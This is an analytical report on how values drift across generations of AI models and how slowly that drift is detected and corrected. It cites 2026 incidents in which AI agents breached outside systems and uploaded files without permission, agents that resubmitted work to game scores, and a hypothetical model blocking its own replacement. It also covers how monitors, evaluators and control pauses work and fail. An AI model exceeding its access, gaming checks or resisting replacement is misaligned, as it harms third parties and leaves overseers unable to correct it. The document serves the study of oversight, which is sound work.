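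The experiments do not fully separate the number of handoffs from the amount of training. After five rounds, the weights in a continuing chain have been trained five times, while those in a restarting chain have been trained once. Roe and colleagues partly addressed this by running one set of restarting chains with 600 pairs of answers per cycle, as many as five rounds of 120 combined. The trait still rose only a little before levelling off, which suggests that more training in a single round does not have the same effect as many rounds in succession, but they tested only one trait in one small model. Nobody has yet tried the companion experiment for self-distillation, which would update the teacher but restart the student from the original model each time.

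Imitation can be harmful. Roe and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a political bias grew as GPT-2, a much older model, trained repeatedly on its own articles. They found that such growth is rare in newer models and across a wider range of traits.

### What restarting does not preserve

Traits can still disappear from a chain that is restarted each generation, although restarting keeps them from growing. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied this loss in two open models with about seven billion weights. For ten generations, they trained a fresh copy of the same base model on 50,000 passages written by its predecessor. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept only 32% of its variety, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared about twice as early as simple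 sentence patterns. The researchers also measured how consistently the text expressed similar meanings in similar forms. This score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by generation three, so a study that ended there would have suggested improvement, but it fell to 0.31 by generation ten. Keeping only the 70% of passages that another model judged most informative and consistent held the score at 0.48, but keeping a random 70% did not help.

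Guo and colleagues also started a chain with artificial text that was as regular as they could make it. By generation ten, it had reached 0.33, close to the 0.31 reached by the chain that started with natural text. Griffiths and Kalish's theory predicts this convergence for learners who share a prior, and in a restarting chain the shared base model supplies that prior.

The study measured language, and values may behave differently. If they follow the same pattern, the behaviours most at risk are those that a model rarely has reason to show. For instance, a model might almost never need to refuse an instruction from its own developer, so its ordinary outputs would contain few examples for a successor to learn from.

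The base model can also restore some of what is lost from the data. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a chain in which each generation was the same small pretrained model, fine-tuned on text from its predecessor. The results differed from the predictions of a simple copying model in a way that suggests a source of knowledge outside the chain. The obvious candidate, according to the paper, is the pretrained weights, which every generation received intact.

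In the owl chains, restarting from the original model worked against the planted trait, because that model had no preference for owls. Whether a restart protects the intended values therefore depends on whether the base model already has them. If it doesn't, the developer has to teach them again each time, and if the developer uses only the predecessor's outputs to do so, the values may fade as the preference for owls did.

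### From experimental rounds to model releases

The rounds in these experiments correspond only loosely to handoffs between released models. Abdel Sadek and colleagues updated the model after every prompt, so each pass through the 20 training prompts contained 20 rounds. Phi-4 reached 94% compliance after four passes (80 updates), and Qwen3 reached 97% after six (120 updates). All of these updates could happen between releases, while a developer was training a single model, so counting releases would miss the drift and slowing them would not prevent it. The result supports measuring drift by the amount of a particular kind of training more than by the number of handoffs.

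The other experiments are closer to a succession of models, but real lineages combine the two kinds of chain. A developer may revise one base model several times and then train a new one. The revisions form a continuing chain, where repeated preference training could make a trait grow. The new base breaks the chain of weights more thoroughly than the restarts in these experiments, which all went back to the same model. It would probably also interrupt subliminal learning through numbers, which has mostly failed between models with different bases. Traits may still pass by other routes, as Vo and colleagues cite research by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which ordinary language carried a trait between models of different designs.

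The models were also small by the standards of 2026. The largest in the three trait experiments had 70 billion weights, and most had between 4 and 14 billion. Size seems to matter for self-distillation. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, complied with harmful requests less often after training, while compliance in the largest, with 32 billion, rose by 64 percentage points. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think this is because larger models respond more strongly to a cue. If the trend continued in still larger models, their results would understate the risk for leading models, but they compared sizes in only one family.

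Planted traits may not last as long as those a model acquires in ordinary training. The owl preference came from 90 examples, and the traits in the restarting persona chains often came from a few dozen. A developer's intended values come from far more material and affect many more kinds of answer, which could make them harder to dislodge. Unintended habits with equally broad support in the data could be just as hard to dislodge.

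In each of these chains, people chose the base model, wrote the prompts, set the filters and decided when to stop, while the models supplied only outputs to learn from. The results therefore concern drift that no model was trying to cause. A model with control over its successor's training data could have much more influence. Aden-Ali and colleagues showed that someone can give a student model a chosen trait by training it on selected parts of an unrelated dataset, and an AI model that chooses training data might be able to do the same.

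## How long outsiders take to notice drift

Vo and colleagues could follow the owl preference through ten generations because they had planted it and knew what to count. An outside observer often doesn't know which habit a lineage of models is picking up, and the developer keeps replacing models during the search. If a test can reveal the drift, the observer mainly needs enough samples, which computers can produce quickly. If the harm appears only in use, or only people can judge it, the observer has to wait, and more computers don't help much.

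### Drift that a test can measure

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1.0% of trials and its successor in 1.1%. Chance alone makes the results of any test vary, so the observer needs enough trials to tell a real difference from luck. A standard formula gives the approximate number of trials for each model:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of misbehaviour. The value of z₁ is 1.96 if the observer accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and z₂ is 0.84 if the observer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The first factor is then about 7.85, the sum in square brackets is 0.0208, and the squared difference between the rates is 0.000001, so the observer needs about 163,000 trials per model.

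Larger differences take far fewer trials to detect. Telling a rate of 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 trials per model. For the same proportional increase, rarer behaviour takes many more trials. Telling 0.010% from 0.011%, a 10% increase, takes about 16.5 million per model.

Automated testing can finish the 326,000 trials for two models in about five and a half hours if each trial takes a minute and 1,000 run at once. If people have to grade the answers at a minute each, 12 graders working full time need about 11 weeks, which is longer than the 60 days between recent Opus models.

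The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Running the same hundred questions thousands of times gives a precise estimate for those questions but little information about any others. The formula also assumes that the test brings out the behaviour, which is not guaranteed. The owl preference, for example, disappeared from the models' answers when the researchers removed the system prompt.

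A model that never misbehaves in 3,000 independent trials could still have a true misbehaviour rate as high as 0.1%, with 95% confidence. At ten million daily conversations, that rate would mean 10,000 cases a day.

Before a release, independent evaluators can test a model only for as long as the developer gives them access. A week would be plenty for the automated trials in this example if the tests were ready, but far too short for the human grading. Deeper investigations take longer still. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took eleven weeks, on a narrower question than whether the models' values had changed. Evaluators could start on each new model before finishing the last and deliver results every two months, but each result would still come eleven weeks after they started, and by then the next model might already be in use.

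### Drift that shows only in use

An evaluator can find out in an afternoon whether a model gives dangerous medical advice. It takes much longer to learn whether slightly too much reassurance leads people to put off seeing a doctor, because the evaluator may have to follow patients for a year, however many copies of the model are running.

Incidents in 2026 give a rough idea of how quickly developers and outsiders notice unwanted behaviour outside a planned test. In the best documented one, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorized access to an Australian portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June, American time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions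 of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. Its staff found the email a day and a half later, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

The portal therefore stayed online for 89 days after the access. Up to 55 of those days passed before OpenAI had documented the incident, about 29 more before it told the agency, and another five before the agency acted. Noticing the incident took the longest, even though OpenAI had records of the run from the start. Services Australia apparently hadn't noticed anything itself. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, a government taskforce will examine why its systems failed to detect the intrusion.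 Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked the inbox OpenAI wrote to only once a day, but that accounts for very little of the delay.

Detection was much faster when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Other developers took months. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during tests dating back to April, according to a July report by Anadolu Agency. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had gained access to three companies' systems during tests in May.

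The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds two older cases, which OpenAI disclosed on 16 September. In both, a model put files on the public internet without permission. The newspaper dates one to October 2025. OpenAI says all the behaviour it disclosed that day was observed in the previous six months, so either it noticed this case long after it happened or one of the dates is wrong.

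The table converts each lag into generations of 60 days. Where only the month is known, it gives a range.

| Incident | Start | End of the lag | Days | 60-day generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, until OpenAI documented it | 18 June 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 55 | 0.9 |
| Medicare portal, until OpenAI told the agency | 18 June 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 84 | 1.4 |
| Hugging Face, until OpenAI traced the attack | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 7–9 | 0.1–0.2 |
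| Anthropic's tests, until disclosure | April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | 91–120 | 1.5–2.0 |
| Google's tests, until confirmation | May 2026 | September 2026 | about 93–145 | 1.6–2.4 |
| OpenAI file upload, until disclosure | April 2026 | 16 September 2026 | 139–168 | 2.3–2.8 |
| OpenAI file upload, until disclosure | October 2025 | 16 September 2026 | 320–350 | 5.3–5.8 |

Nothing shows that any of these models learned the behaviour from a predecessor, so the table measures only how quickly people noticed and disclosed these incidents, not how quickly they notice inherited drift. Drift would probably take longer to notice. Unlike an intrusion, a small shift across millions of ordinary answers has no victim and leaves no traces on a particular day. The table also leaves out incidents that nobody has noticed yet.

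Every case except the Hugging Face attack took longer than one generation to reach the people affected or the public. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a week before it emailed Services Australia. The Hugging Face attack may have been the exception because Hugging Face itself noticed the attack and said so publicly, so OpenAI knew there was something to look for.

OpenAI's reporting habits caused some of the delay in disclosure. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company describing its past disclosures as "ad hoc". The company had often waited to collect several cases in one report, or had added them to system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Outsiders who rely on the next model's system card learn about a fault only when that model comes out.

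OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, is meant to make disclosure more systematic. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then decide how much investigation it needs. The targets are six business days for cases ready to publish and 12 for those needing a minor investigation, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack would have been treated as a complex case, because that track is meant particularly for cases involving third parties. The incidents that matter most to outsiders may therefore have no deadline, although Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of complex cases as soon as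 possible.

The framework can shorten only the time after someone has noticed. Its reports describe single cases, and OpenAI warns that they don't indicate how often misalignment occurs. To tell whether a model misbehaves more than its predecessor, an observer needs rates for both.

### How long fraud lasts in companies

Companies are slow to notice misconduct too. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, analyses 2,402 cases in which people used their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection. The median was eight months for frauds by ordinary employees and 23 months for frauds by owners or executives.

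The average departing S&P 1500 chief executive had served 8.5 years. Twelve months is about 12% of that, and the 23 months that companies typically take to discover a fraud by an executive is about 23%, or about a third of Korn Ferry's shorter average of 5.9 years. OpenAI told Services Australia about its agent after 84 days, which is about an eighth of the time companies take to discover an executive's fraud but 140% of a 60-day handoff interval. OpenAI had already released another main model by then, whereas the executive would probably still be in office when the fraud was discovered. To match the executives' 23%, someone would have to notice an AI model's misbehaviour within two weeks. Of the cases in the table, only the Hugging Face attack was noticed that quickly.

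Fraud is an imperfect stand-in for drift. Most fraudsters hide what they do (only 11% of the cases involved no concealment), whereas accidental drift in a model involves no concealment. But fraud is a crime with a measurable loss, which gives people a reason to investigate. A company can gradually give safety less priority without breaking any law, so its board could take longer than 23 months to notice. The figures also leave out frauds that nobody caught.

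Frauds lasted a median of six months when surveillance caught them, seven when automated transaction monitoring did, 18 when external auditors did, and 24 when the police notified the organization. Part of the difference may arise because each method finds different kinds of fraud. Still, it suggests that AI developers could notice drift much sooner with continuous monitoring than outsiders can with occasional audits.

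Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees. A dishonest executive works among people who may become suspicious and report the fraud. AI agents, by contrast, increasingly work among other agents, and people read few of their transcripts. OpenAI's rule that any employee can flag a case helps only if an employee sees the behaviour.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor or with the original

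Slow drift is easier to detect by comparing the latest model with the original than with its predecessor. Suppose the rate of misbehaviour starts at 1.0% and rises by 0.1 percentage points at every handoff. The table, calculated with the sample-size formula, shows how many trials per model an observer needs to detect the rise by comparing the latest model with the original.

| Handoffs since the original | Days at 60 per handoff | Rate of misbehaviour | Trials needed per model |
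|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1.1% | 163,000 |
| 2 | 120 | 1.2% | 42,700 |
| 5 | 300 | 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 10 | 600 | 2.0% | 2,300 |

With 2,300 trials per model, an observer who compares each model with its predecessor has only about a 6% chance of finding a significant difference at any given handoff, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. With the same number of trials, an observer who compares the tenth successor with the original has an 80% chance of detecting the drift.

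Comparing successors with the original therefore makes small tests useful, but only once the drift has added up. Ten handoffs take 20 months, and by then the rate has doubled. An observer who wants to detect drift after the first handoff has to run the 163,000 trials.

*SAHOO* automates the comparison with the original model. It calculates a Goal Drift Index from how far the current answers differ from the first model's in meaning, vocabulary, format and overall distribution, with meaning weighted most heavily. The improvement process stops if the index rises above a threshold, which the researchers set using a few trial tasks. They tested it on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthfulness, with up to 20 rounds of improvement each. The average index was between 0.32 and 0.35, depending on the type of task, and the threshold was 0.44. In 68 of the tasks, the index tended to rise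 from round to round.

The experiment tests the method of measurement more than it tests inheritance. In every round, the researchers prompted the same small model to improve its answer, so no successor learned anything from a predecessor. With 63 tasks of each type, the tests could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5% and 91.5%, so its precise results deserve some caution.

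A more basic problem is that the index measures any kind of change. It can rise when a system corrects its wrong answers as well as when the system deteriorates, so an observer still has to judge whether a change is for the worse.

The original model also becomes less useful as a reference over time. It may be unable to attempt tasks that its tenth successor does routinely, such as running a research project for a day, which leaves an observer nothing to compare. The observer could adopt a new reference model for each new kind of task and keep the old one for the old tasks. But any drift that occurred before the new reference existed would become part of the standard for the new tasks.

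### When the judge changes too

Grading 326,000 answers by hand is slow, so developers often use an AI model to do it. They replace that model too, which can cause evaluator drift. If the evaluator's bias is constant, a trend may still be visible because the bias affects every generation in the same way, but a changing evaluator can hide a real trend or create a false one.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of trials and its successor in 2%. If the developer also replaces a judge that catches every case with one that misses half, the measured rate is 1% both times. An observer who has kept the original model and questions will still miss the increase if they reuse the old score instead of scoring the original model again with the new judge.

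A shared lineage makes this more likely. A model that has come to flatter people more may also tolerate more flattery in the answers it grades. The observer's ability to detect the drift would then decline as fast as the drift grew.

Evaluators can separate the two changes by storing the answers and having both judges grade both sets. In the example, the old judge would report 1% for the old model and 2% for the new one, while the new judge would report 0.5% and 1%. Both judges' results would show that misbehaviour had doubled, and the gap between them would show that the new judge was more lenient. This takes little effort with automated judges, but it works only if the old judge can understand the new model's answers, which may become harder as models improve.

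Scores at two points aren't enough to trace drift through a lineage. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* proposes assessing individual versions, each accepted update, the cumulative path, and what passes to descendants. It also warns that finding the same fault in several successors doesn't prove they inherited it. The fault could instead have a shared cause, such as the same batch of data, and an outsider who can't see how the developer trained the models has little chance of telling the difference.

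### What one study of real releases found, and when

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* shows what a fixed test can reveal and how late the results can arrive. Researchers at Appen, which supplies data for AI training, gave the same 726 prompts to four models and later to their successors. Professional testers had written the prompts to elicit harmful answers. Half were text only, and half combined text with an image. People rated all the answers.

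The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 19% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5, and from 9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The GPT figures are averages of attacks with images, whose success rate rose from 9% to 27%, and attacks with text alone, whose success rate fell from 30% to 26%. An observer who tested only text would have concluded that GPT-5 was slightly safer.

The paper gives two sets of figures for the older models, so the size of the drift is uncertain. The percentages used here come from its appendix. The main text puts GPT-4o's rate below 7% for both kinds of prompt and Claude Sonnet 3.5's below 3%, which would make both increases considerably larger. For Qwen, the appendix shows a fall from 39% to 34%, but the main text's figures imply almost no change.

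The raters also changed between the two rounds, with 17 people rating the first set of answers and 12 the second. The researchers adjusted for differences between individual raters, but if the second group was stricter as a whole, the models it rated would tend to look more harmful. Stricter rating can't explain all of the change, since Pixtral's rate fell while the rates for GPT and Claude rose. Having one group rate a sample of answers from both rounds would have shown whether the second group was stricter.

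The newer GPT and Claude models refused outright much less often than the older ones. If a developer deliberately made a model less quick to refuse, some of the increase in harmful answers may be a side effect of that change, though the testers' prompts would still succeed more often.

The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. That is three generations at 60 days each, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 by then. Each of the 12 people in the second round rated about 2,900 answers, which would take 48 hours at a minute per answer, so most of the delay probably came from preparing the study, analysing the results and writing them up. Researchers could shorten the delay by publishing scores from a standing test as each model comes out and leaving the analysis for later.

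### Records that are hard to read

Outsiders might notice drift sooner if they could read the records of how developers build new models, but automated research produces records that even insiders find hard to read. Four to six AI agents working together on a research problem for 16 hours can submit a couple of hundred findings. In such runs with Claude agents, the agents' descriptions of their work became steadily harder to follow because they used more and more abbreviations and terms that made sense only to someone who had read everything that came before.

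A rising score is not a reliable substitute for reading the record. In one run the score improved steadily, and the researcher in charge thought all the agents had stayed on task. The researchers then questioned copies of the agents from various points in the run and found that one had made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row so that random variation in the scoring might favour one. The cheating was minor and didn't spoil the overall result. In another run, the researcher had dismissed the agents' work as worthless, but the same kind of questioning turned up stretches of real research.

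Asking the agents is much quicker than reading hundreds of submissions, but it works only while they answer honestly. An observer worried about drift can't assume this, because a lineage that had become less honest would give less reliable answers about its own work.

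## Correcting drift before the next handoff

Suppose it takes a year to notice drift, decide what to do and correct it. That is about 12% of an 8.5-year tenure, so a company's board would probably still be dealing with the leader who caused the problem. An AI developer that replaces its main model every 60 days would have made six handoffs in that time.

Whether drift is corrected before the next handoff therefore depends on the ratio of the correction lag to the handoff interval. A lag of a year is short compared with the handoff interval at a company but long compared with that of an AI lineage, whereas a week would be short for both. In most of the AI incidents disclosed in 2026, at least one handoff interval passed before the public or the people affected heard anything, and correcting a model's behaviour takes more time.

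### Why a late correction has to be weak

Delay also limits how strongly a developer can correct. A simple equation illustrates this:

x(n+1) = x(n) + d − k·x(n−m)

Here x(n) is the drift in generation n, d is the drift each handoff adds, and m is the delay in generations. The strength of the correction, k, is the share of the measured drift the developer removes at each handoff. Drift stops changing when each correction removes as much as each handoff adds, so if it settles, it settles at d/k. With no delay, the equation is the same as the earlier one with a pull, where *a* equals 1 − k. The developer can then set k to 1 and remove all the drift every time, which leaves only the d from the latest handoff.

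Strong correction overshoots when it is delayed by six generations. If each handoff makes a model one point too lenient, and the developer removes half of the drift measured six generations earlier, the drift peaks at 7.5 points in generations 8 and 9 and returns to zero by generation 14. But the next correction is based on the measurement from generation 8, so it subtracts 3.75 points when there is no drift left to remove. By generation 20 the model is 11.5 points too strict, and the later swings are even larger.

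The swings die out only if k stays below about 0.24. To avoid swings altogether, k can't exceed about 0.057, and at that value the drift settles at about 18d. The table gives both limits for other delays.

| Delay in generations | At 60 days each | Swings die out if k is below | No swings if k is at most | Drift that remains at that k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2 | 1 | 1d |
| 1 | 2 months | 1 | 0.25 | 4d |
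| 3 | 6 months | 0.45 | 0.105 | 9.5d |
| 6 | 1 year | 0.24 | 0.057 | 18d |
| 12 | 2 years | 0.13 | 0.029 | 34d |

This is only an illustration. It assumes that every handoff adds the same drift in the same direction, that the observer measures drift accurately, and that the size of each correction depends only on the old measurement. The last assumption is pessimistic, because a developer who tracks the corrections made since that measurement can subtract them from it and remove the rest at once. Drift then settles at 7d, the amount added by the six handoffs since the measurement and the newest one. Tracking corrections can't remove drift that nobody has measured yet, but a developer who knew that the drift was steady could allow for it in advance.

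A company with a one-year lag is close to the first row, so about one handoff's worth of drift remains. That could still be a lot, because a new chief executive may change more than a new model does.

### Quick rollbacks and yearly audits

In the fastest well-known correction, OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, about a twentieth of a 60-day interval between handoffs. Users had noticed the flattery immediately, and OpenAI still had the previous version to restore.

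Developers can roll back to any model whose weights they have kept. A rollback works well when one release causes an obvious fault. It works less well against slow drift, because no single release caused it and the previous version is nearly as bad. Going back six generations would remove a year of drift, but also a year of improvements, and customers might not accept the loss. A rollback also leaves the cause in place. If the training method makes each model slightly more flattering, the restored model's successors will drift in the same way. The developer must also find and discard any training data that the faulty models wrote, or a clean model may learn the habit from it.

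Public institutions mostly move more slowly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. Illinois will require annual audits of leading AI developers from 2028. At the current pace, about six handoffs would occur between audits, and a fault that appeared at a random time would be present for six months on average before the next audit began.

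Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate those models and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. The Commission can use these powers at any time of year. But it has to learn of a problem before it can investigate, and the developer may have released another model before the investigation ends.

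A law could instead tie its checks to handoffs. In November 2026, Amodei proposed that developers assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it, when they start using it internally and when they release it, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Regulators could block any of these steps if the model posed an unacceptable risk. More handoffs would then mean more checks, though regulators would need enough staff to keep up.

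### Automated repair

Correction might also speed up if AI systems do the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked whether AI agents could repair ten known failures, including flattery, deception, power-seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model with two to seven billion weights. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It then kept trying for up to 48 hours. The score combined three to five public tests and measured how much the method closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. A method that failed to improve the result on any one of the tests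 scored zero.

The researchers also tried to rule out shortcuts. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on test questions, and a monitor read their code before each run. A separate evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For each failure, the researchers kept one further test hidden from the agents.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's summary. All ten improved results on the hidden test and still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the original. For seven of the failures, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the people could not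 test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In another experiment, which was closer to a real handoff, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model, before Opus had gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and the repaired model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sixty hours is about 4% of a 60-day interval, so if repairs were always this quick, acting on drift would take up almost none of the correction lag.

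Noticing drift would still take as long as before. The agents began with a named failure and tests that measured it, and without tests they have nothing to improve. If a lineage gradually became too reassuring about medical symptoms, someone would have to recognize the problem and design a test for it before agents could start correcting it.

Repairs can also cause drift. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten of the main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The evaluator accepted these losses because, with so few test questions, it could reliably detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. If a developer made such a repair at every handoff and compared each model only with the one before, the models could lose a large part of an ability in a year without failing any check. The study also didn't test whether repairs survive further reinforcement learning,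 the trial-and-error training in which a model is rewarded for good results, though a successor usually goes through a lot of it.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. They mostly reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance, and none of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. But the agents made little effort to hide what they were doing, and the monitor that caught them was another copy of Opus 4.8. In a lineage that had drifted towards dishonesty, the model making the repairs and the one monitoring it could both be dishonest.

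### Whether repair can keep up with progress

If AI halved both the handoff interval and the correction lag, the ratio between them would stay the same. But if developers released a model every 30 days while the lag fell only from a year to nine months, the delay would grow from six generations to nine. If each handoff still added the same drift, the drift remaining in the equation would rise from 18d to about 26d, even though corrections were faster.

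Lermen expects automation to favour capability research over alignment research. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, so an automated researcher gets a clear result, and a model can't easily pretend to be better at programming than it is. Honesty and acceptance of human control are harder to define and score. Alignment research also has to settle conceptual questions, such as what a system should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

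Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. Lermen cites Anthropic's examination of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model's internal activity showed signs that it recognized an evaluation in 29% of transcripts, though it mentioned this in only about 1%. An automated researcher that optimized test results could therefore produce a model that behaves better only in tests.

The ten repairs count against the strongest version of Lermen's argument, because some parts of alignment can evidently be scored and improved just as a program's speed can. Anthropic's June essay describes an earlier experiment that also supports this conclusion, in which Claude agents investigated how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers, while two human researchers recovered 23% in about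 a week. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Chen and colleagues share part of Lermen's concern. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. But some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and measuring them would take many such runs. Alignment would then still improve, but perhaps more slowly than capability. OpenAI likewise says it can't assume progress on alignment and safety will keep pace. Neither Lermen nor Chen and colleagues measured the two speeds side by side, so the size of any gap is unknown.

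Lermen also considers a more extreme case, in which alignment fails in a system far more capable than people. Such a system might misrepresent its intentions and prevent its own replacement. Developers could then no longer rely on returning to an earlier model, retraining or pausing, and the ratio of lag to interval would hardly matter.

### Checks before the handoff

A developer can avoid the delay by testing a model before it takes over. In the equation, a check that removes only a tenth of the existing drift at every handoff leaves 10d, while the best correction without swings leaves 18d if it arrives a year late. This holds only for drift that the check can detect, and only if the developer measures each model against a fixed reference.

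Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that OpenAI stopped a handoff in September 2026. The company cancelled the model's October launch because it had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

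OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, nearly two months after it scrapped the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). That was about 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, almost the same as the 77 days between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had skipped one public handoff without falling behind its usual pace, so a gate doesn't have to slow a lineage much. Such a gate may also give outsiders little extra time to investigate.

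A gate on public releases doesn't stop the other kind of handoff, because a model that never reaches customers can still write code or training data for its successor. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, replied to Amodei's call for a slowdown by saying that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would protect customers but do little to prevent drift from one model to the next.

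Embedded evaluators could watch the internal handoffs. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading developer give a team of outsiders permanent access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI soon followed. Six METR researchers have had such access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026).

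Evaluators inside the company don't have to wait for a release, so they could notice drift much sooner, but the company might not decide or act any faster. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the idea but says that companies have held back from giving full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also worries that mandatory tests and audits achieve little unless a bad result has consequences. If an evaluator finds drift in a week but can't delay the next model, only the time to detection gets shorter.

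### Pauses and waiting periods

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller runs provided evidence about how the model behaved. It released GPT-6 Astra 16 days after announcing these measures.

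OpenAI also introduced closer monitoring, which aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't rule out a real violation within 30 minutes of a serious alert, they are supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A correction lag of about an hour is excellent for a break-in, but gradual drift would not trigger an alert.

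The second pause followed an incident in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, with internet access barred during training. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Like most of the August measures, this was containment work, which would limit the damage a drifted model could do but would not bring its values closer to the intended ones.

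Anthropic chose a longer delay, though no incident prompted it. It postponed its next frontier model's pretraining, the long first phase that produces a new base model, by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. Diario TI reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and that more than 100 others will follow. Pretraining had not begun as of early December 2026, and Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

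Anthropic also adopted a waiting period aimed at handoffs. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

These proposals quantify an aim from Amodei's September essay. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of the time, but that they can learn a great deal from current models. He believes a slowdown that gained "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to advance alignment. That would give an outside observer with a one-year correction lag time for one or two more complete corrections.

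Fourteen days is a small step towards that goal. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a case with six more generations of Claude and finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because people and older models can continue capability research during each wait.

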